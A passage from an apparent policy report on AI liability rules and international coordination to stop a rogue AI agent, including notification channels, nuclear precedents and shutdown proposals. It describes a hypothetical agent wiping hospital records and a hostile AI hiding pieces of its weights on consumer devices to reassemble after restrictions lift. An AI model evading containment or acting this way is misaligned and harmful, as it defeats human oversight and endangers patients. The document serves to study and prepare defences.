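The space rules are better suited to a loss of control. The Soviet Union was still liable for Cosmos 954 after the satellite fell out of orbit, and a state could likewise remain liable for a dangerous model that a company had published from its territory. But unlike a satellite, which falls only once, a model could cause harm for years as people copy and retrain it, so states would probably insist on a time limit or accept liability only for the most capable models. An industry fund might be easier to agree on, since victims could claim from it without finding out who had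 run the copy that harmed them.

### Do limits subsidise risk?

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the law limits the developer's liability to $15 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer and its insurers would expect to pay only $15 million of it. Potential victims, many of them abroad, in effect subsidize the developer by bearing the other $85 million, which gives it less reason to prevent the accident.

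Trout replies that a company can never pay more than it is worth, so a limit well above that amount, with compulsory insurance, would give victims more than unlimited liability without insurance. Trout also doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. The reply is sound for a high limit, but if a developer is worth more than the limit, the limit protects its shareholders at the victims' expense.

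Governments could instead cap the amount of insurance they require and leave liability unlimited. German law requires nuclear operators to have €2.5 billion available but makes them liable for any amount. Japan also sets no limit on liability, and the owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, although it needed extensive government support. This approach would avoid most of the subsidy and still guarantee victims a minimum sum.

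### Why would countries with developers join?

A treaty would impose new costs on A, mostly to benefit foreigners. Tran expects competition between the United States and China to make any agreement harder, since each may put its own advantage ahead of protecting people abroad. If those two countries stayed out of an AI liability treaty, most victims of frontier models would have no right to compensation under it, just as Chernobyl's foreign victims had none under the nuclear liability treaties.

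The space convention shows that rivals can agree on liability when each could harm the other. The Soviet Union and the United States each launched satellites that could have fallen on the other. The United States and China are exposed to each other's AI in a similar way. D is in a weaker position because it has no frontier developers and so can't offer A protection in return.

Developers may also see an advantage in joining. The nuclear conventions protect companies that export reactors from lawsuits abroad. After India passed a law in 2010 that let plant operators claim against their suppliers, American reactor companies held back from building there. AI companies might accept strict liability under one set of rules to avoid being sued under many different ones. Countries with large markets could also refuse models from states that stayed out.

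### Catastrophes too large to compensate

No company, insurer or government could compensate the survivors of a catastrophe that killed much of the world's population. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, accepts this and proposes that developers pay the government a fee before training a powerful model. The fee would help fund safety research and would depend on the estimated risk. Nuclear operators once paid the US government for cover, but the charge depended on a plant's maximum power, so making a plant safer didn't reduce it.

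To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers. Each would give an estimate and predict what the others would say. The government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too. The government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

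Experts who answer honestly may still be badly wrong, and there are no past disasters to check their estimates against. If they put the chance of a $10 trillion loss at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $1 billion, but at 1 in a million it would be $10 million.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would instead have courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that point to a risk of an uninsurable one. Courts would at least start from an actual accident. Trout objects that judges and juries would struggle to estimate the connection between the smaller accident and the larger risk, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers rather than improving safety.

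Either approach could make developers more careful, but only where it applied. If A charged a large fee and its neighbour charged none, a developer could train its model there instead, and the risk to D would be the same.

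## How could countries coordinate an emergency stop?

To stop the agent while it is still wiping the hospitals' records, country D needs fast help from governments and companies in A, B and C. A compensation scheme would not stop the agent, and today D would have to improvise most of the help it needs.

### From detection to restart

A joint stop has seven steps, and few of them have any international arrangement behind them.

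| Step | What it takes in the hospital case | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The hospitals or a company's monitor notices the agent | Company monitoring and national cybersecurity centres |
| Notify | D warns C, or A warns D | A UN directory of cyber contacts; a US–China channel, once it opens |
| Identify the source | Someone links the attack to a machine, a customer and a model | Contacts among cybersecurity teams and police |
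| Agree on the action | Governments choose what to turn off | Nothing specific to AI |
| Carry it out | A, B and C each get a company to act | National laws, in a few countries |
| Verify | D sees the attacks end, and A and C check for copies | No joint procedure |
| Restart | Governments agree that the danger has passed | No joint procedure |

Suppose detection takes 2 hours, notification 6, tracing 12, negotiation 24 and the shutdown itself 1. The agent runs for 45 hours in total. A kill switch that worked instantly would save one hour, while an agreement made in advance that cut negotiation to 2 hours would save 22. These figures are invented, but real delays can be much longer. After OpenAI found the Medicare breach, notification alone took at least 29 days.

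Some steps can overlap, since C can turn off the machines before anyone has identified the model.

### Whom D can call today

Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials whom governments can contact about serious cyber incidents, and more than 100 countries have named someone. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, also run contact points that answer around the clock and can help preserve computer records. These contacts could help D reach C's officials hours sooner, but they don't oblige C to turn anything off.

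The EU has more detailed reporting rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Even two days is slow if an agent wipes another hospital's records every hour. The reports go to European authorities, which have no set procedure for warning countries outside the EU.

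Government AI institutes from several countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, test models together through an international network. The institutes know the developers and one another, which would help in an emergency. But their joint work is research, and China is not a member of the network.

The UN's two new AI bodies, a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a regular dialogue among governments, are not designed to handle emergencies. The Security Council can order states to act, but the United States and China can each veto an order.

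### The US–China channel

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement, which refers to "SI incidents" (for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term), and that of China's State Council, which refers to "AI incidents".

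On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. It also cited commentator Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

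Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said there would be more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The next round of the two countries' AI dialogue was due on 27 November (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

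Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The lower threshold seems better for alerts, because a minor breach may be the only warning before a worse one.

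Triolo also said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, officials in Washington might have a direct line to Beijing but no information about incidents to share.

A channel also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Relations between the two militaries have improved since then, and their working group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November 2026 (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). Technical staff who speak every week might keep talking even when a dispute stops ministers from doing so.

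Even a perfect US–China channel would be of little use to D, because neither country has promised to warn anyone else.

### The nuclear precedent

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad. Two days later, a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. By September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. They moved so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before.

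If an accident could send significant radiation across a border, the convention requires the country where it happened to notify the affected states at once, directly or through the IAEA. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and how it may develop. Each member also names a contact point that is always available.

An AI version could require A to tell D which model and machines were involved, how to recognise the agent's traffic, which credentials it had taken and what had stopped it elsewhere. This information would have been useful to Hugging Face and Australia.

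It would be harder to enforce than the nuclear rule. Sweden could measure the fallout, whereas the best evidence of an AI incident is often in a company's private logs, and the company's government may not know about the incident. Even when other countries can measure the harm, the country responsible may not admit to it. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source.

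Under the convention, countries accepted a duty to warn their neighbours but gave foreign governments no power to shut down or otherwise control their reactors. They might accept the same terms for AI.

### Containing a system outside human control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for responding after prevention fails. It separates cases where people can regain control, though at extreme cost, from cases where they cannot. A response plan is useful only in the recoverable cases. For the others, governments have to prepare beforehand so that no system becomes impossible to dislodge.

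He divides recoverable cases by cause. For accidental failures, such as many agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he would use circuit breakers. These are automatic cut-offs, like those on stock exchanges, that staff can reset quickly. If an AI works against its operators, he would have officials take increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they had verified that the system was contained.

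The measures fall into three classes:

- Class 0 goes no further than a single data centre.
- Class 1 disrupts cloud regions, networks or robots.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people.

Officials should move up a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for when humanity is about to lose control of its future.

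The hospital case belongs in Class 0, since turning off one data centre would stop the agent. But D can't turn it off unless C agrees. The classes are based on how much equipment has to stop, so they don't account for the number of governments that have to agree.

A contained system may resume when the restrictions end, so containment alone is not enough. Gruetzemacher imagines a hostile AI that hides pieces of its weights on consumers' devices, along with a program that follows the news and reassembles them once officials relax. That scenario is speculative, but restarting too early is a real danger. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of the company resuming its tests in July. Gruetzemacher proposes restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until staff confirm that the threat is gone.

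He also recommends keeping physical controls that software can't override, such as manual shutdowns for power plants and a requirement that robots stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. He would also protect supplies of food, medicine and power, so that leaders would dare to order a drastic shutdown. He calls such measures politically tractable. That is plausible for the physical controls, but preparing a country to live without its networks would be very expensive.

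Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out the international side. He says no country could manage a widely distributed system alone without violating other countries' sovereignty.

### Stopping AI through its chips

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, covers a wider halt, in which governments jointly restrict the training or use of dangerous models. Governments would do this mainly by controlling computing power. They would track advanced chips, gather them in registered data centres and inspect how people use them.

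The researchers rate how ready each measure is. Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres need no new technology. There are no working prototypes yet of chips that report their own location or of usage controls built into chips. Most of the halt plans they examine depend on at least some measures at this early stage.

Authorities would first have to find the machines running a rogue system, perhaps from its internet addresses. Cloud and payment companies could slow its spread by checking that their customers were human. Once the machines were found, turning off data centres would be fairly simple. If copies had reached personal computers, the remaining options would include cutting power to parts of the grid and destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses. The researchers say it is unclear whether even these would work.

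A ban on making new AI chips would need less cooperation. A few dozen factories make the most advanced ones, and rival states can check from outside that a factory is idle. The researchers think one state could impose such a ban alone as a last resort, though they prefer coordination. The ban would limit future systems but would not stop an agent already attacking D.

### Agreements ready before a crisis

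Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that governments in a crisis mostly activate arrangements they already have. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of greenhouse gases. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to agree, so they could move quickly when the politics changed. The 1986 nuclear convention also supports this argument.

Chatham House therefore recommends drafting AI agreements now, with fixed core duties and details that governments can adapt to the crisis. Governments could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until the agreement takes effect. That would make drafting easier, but D and C would then be arguing about those questions while the agent was running. A draft that settled what C must do in the first hour might save much more time.

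The institute also wants national emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, which courts would scrutinize. Officials could demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions. Teams of technical experts based in the network of AI institutes would help across borders, starting among allies. The institute expects binding global rules on autonomous systems to be decades away, so it asks developers to build kill switches now.

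*Living Without an AI Kill Switch* (Woods, 2026) also puts preparation ahead of a treaty. Woods thinks a simple switch no longer exists, if it ever did. She proposes that the G20 set up expert groups on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats, even if the United States or China refused. The experts would meet regularly before any crisis, as G7 finance officials do, and then write rules for sharing information.

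She bases those rules on the International Health Regulations, which she says let countries report an outbreak without fear of reprisal. That protection is weak in practice. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. If a country reported a dangerous AI failure, other countries might likewise ban its AI models.

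The regulations also let the World Health Organization act on reports from unofficial sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them, which would be more useful to D. A similar body for AI could take a report from a hospital and ask A to confirm it, even if the developer had told nobody.

### Drills and crisis exercises

The campaign group ControlAI proposes an international switch in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*. A leader who learned that a model was catastrophically dangerous would tell other leaders, and each would shut down every system trained with nearly as much computing power. To keep the arrangement working, ControlAI suggests turning off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for anyone who doesn't comply.

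A drill of ten minutes a year would cause little downtime and would show hospitals and banks how much they depend on these services. But the interruption could leave work half done, and the drill wouldn't reach copies of published weights. Computing power is also a crude basis for choosing which models to stop. If a faulty tool made one company's agent go wrong, the rule would shut down competitors' harmless models and might miss a smaller dangerous one.

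Governments and researchers have tried less disruptive exercises. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to work through a cyber incident involving an AI system. A larger exercise in September included some foreign officials. The agency used the results to write a guide to voluntary information sharing. RAND has run a game in which players advised the US president after AI-driven cyberattacks of uncertain origin. The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed, which suggests that tracing the source matters as much as having a kill switch.

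The nuclear system gets much more practice. The IAEA checks whether countries' contact points respond and runs a large exercise every few years. The one in June 2025 simulated an accident at a Romanian power plant, and more than 75 countries took part.

There seems to be no public record of governments jointly practising the shutdown of an AI system. A small drill could still be useful. D would call C at three in the morning, give the address of a machine running a harmless test agent, and measure how long C took to find the owner, turn the machine off and prove it was off. That would test most of the steps without interrupting anyone's service.

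### If a major state refuses

The five proposals would need different countries to join, and a refusal would harm some much more than others.

| Proposal | Who would hold authority | Who must join | Main cost | If a major state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher's response plan | National authorities, and top leaders for the harshest measures | Every state where the system runs | Preparation, and damage from shutdowns | The system may survive there |
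| Chip controls in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | Governments jointly, with inspections | States with many advanced chips or chip factories | Slower progress and intrusive monitoring | Its developers carry on |
| Chatham House's procedures | National governments, with advice from AI institutes | Allies at first | Staff time and training | Allies can still warn and help one another |
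| Woods's expert groups | National governments | As much of the G20 as possible | Regular meetings and staff | The groups lose access to its developers' records |
| ControlAI's switch | National leaders | Every state with advanced AI | Drills and unnecessary shutdowns | Its services continue and may gain customers |

A country's refusal to act matters most when an AI system can copy itself. Suppose 15% of the copies are in a country that refuses, and every other country stops all of its own. If the number of copies doubles daily, it will return to the original total in about 2.7 days. But if all the copies use one hosted model, only the developer's home country has to cooperate.

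### The dispute over binding powers

VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China took the same position (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but that doesn't mean he would accept a foreign order to shut down a Chinese model. By contrast, US representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence.

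Competition explains much of countries' reluctance to coordinate. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion, VOA reported, that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Each country could therefore suspect that the other's request to stop a model was a trick to slow its own progress. Reporting an incident can also reveal a weakness that the other side could exploit. According to AsiaOne, Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

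Another objection is that an authority able to halt every advanced model could abuse that power to shut down a political opponent's model or protect a favoured company. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* acknowledges that its measures, which include tracking the location of key researchers and monitoring their computers, would greatly expand governments' international authority over AI. The paper argues that governments will need even more invasive measures if they wait until dangerous systems are in use. That may be true of systems that anyone can run at home, but it is a weak reason to put scientists under surveillance now.

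These objections are much weaker against a duty to warn than against a power to halt whole models. Voluntary notification has already failed Australia, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a legal duty. Governments could also agree to turn off a particular agent that is attacking another country. Neither the United States nor China would lose its position in the race by doing so. C would need protection against false requests, so the agreement should specify what D has to send, such as the machine's address, the times of the attacks and a sample of the commands.
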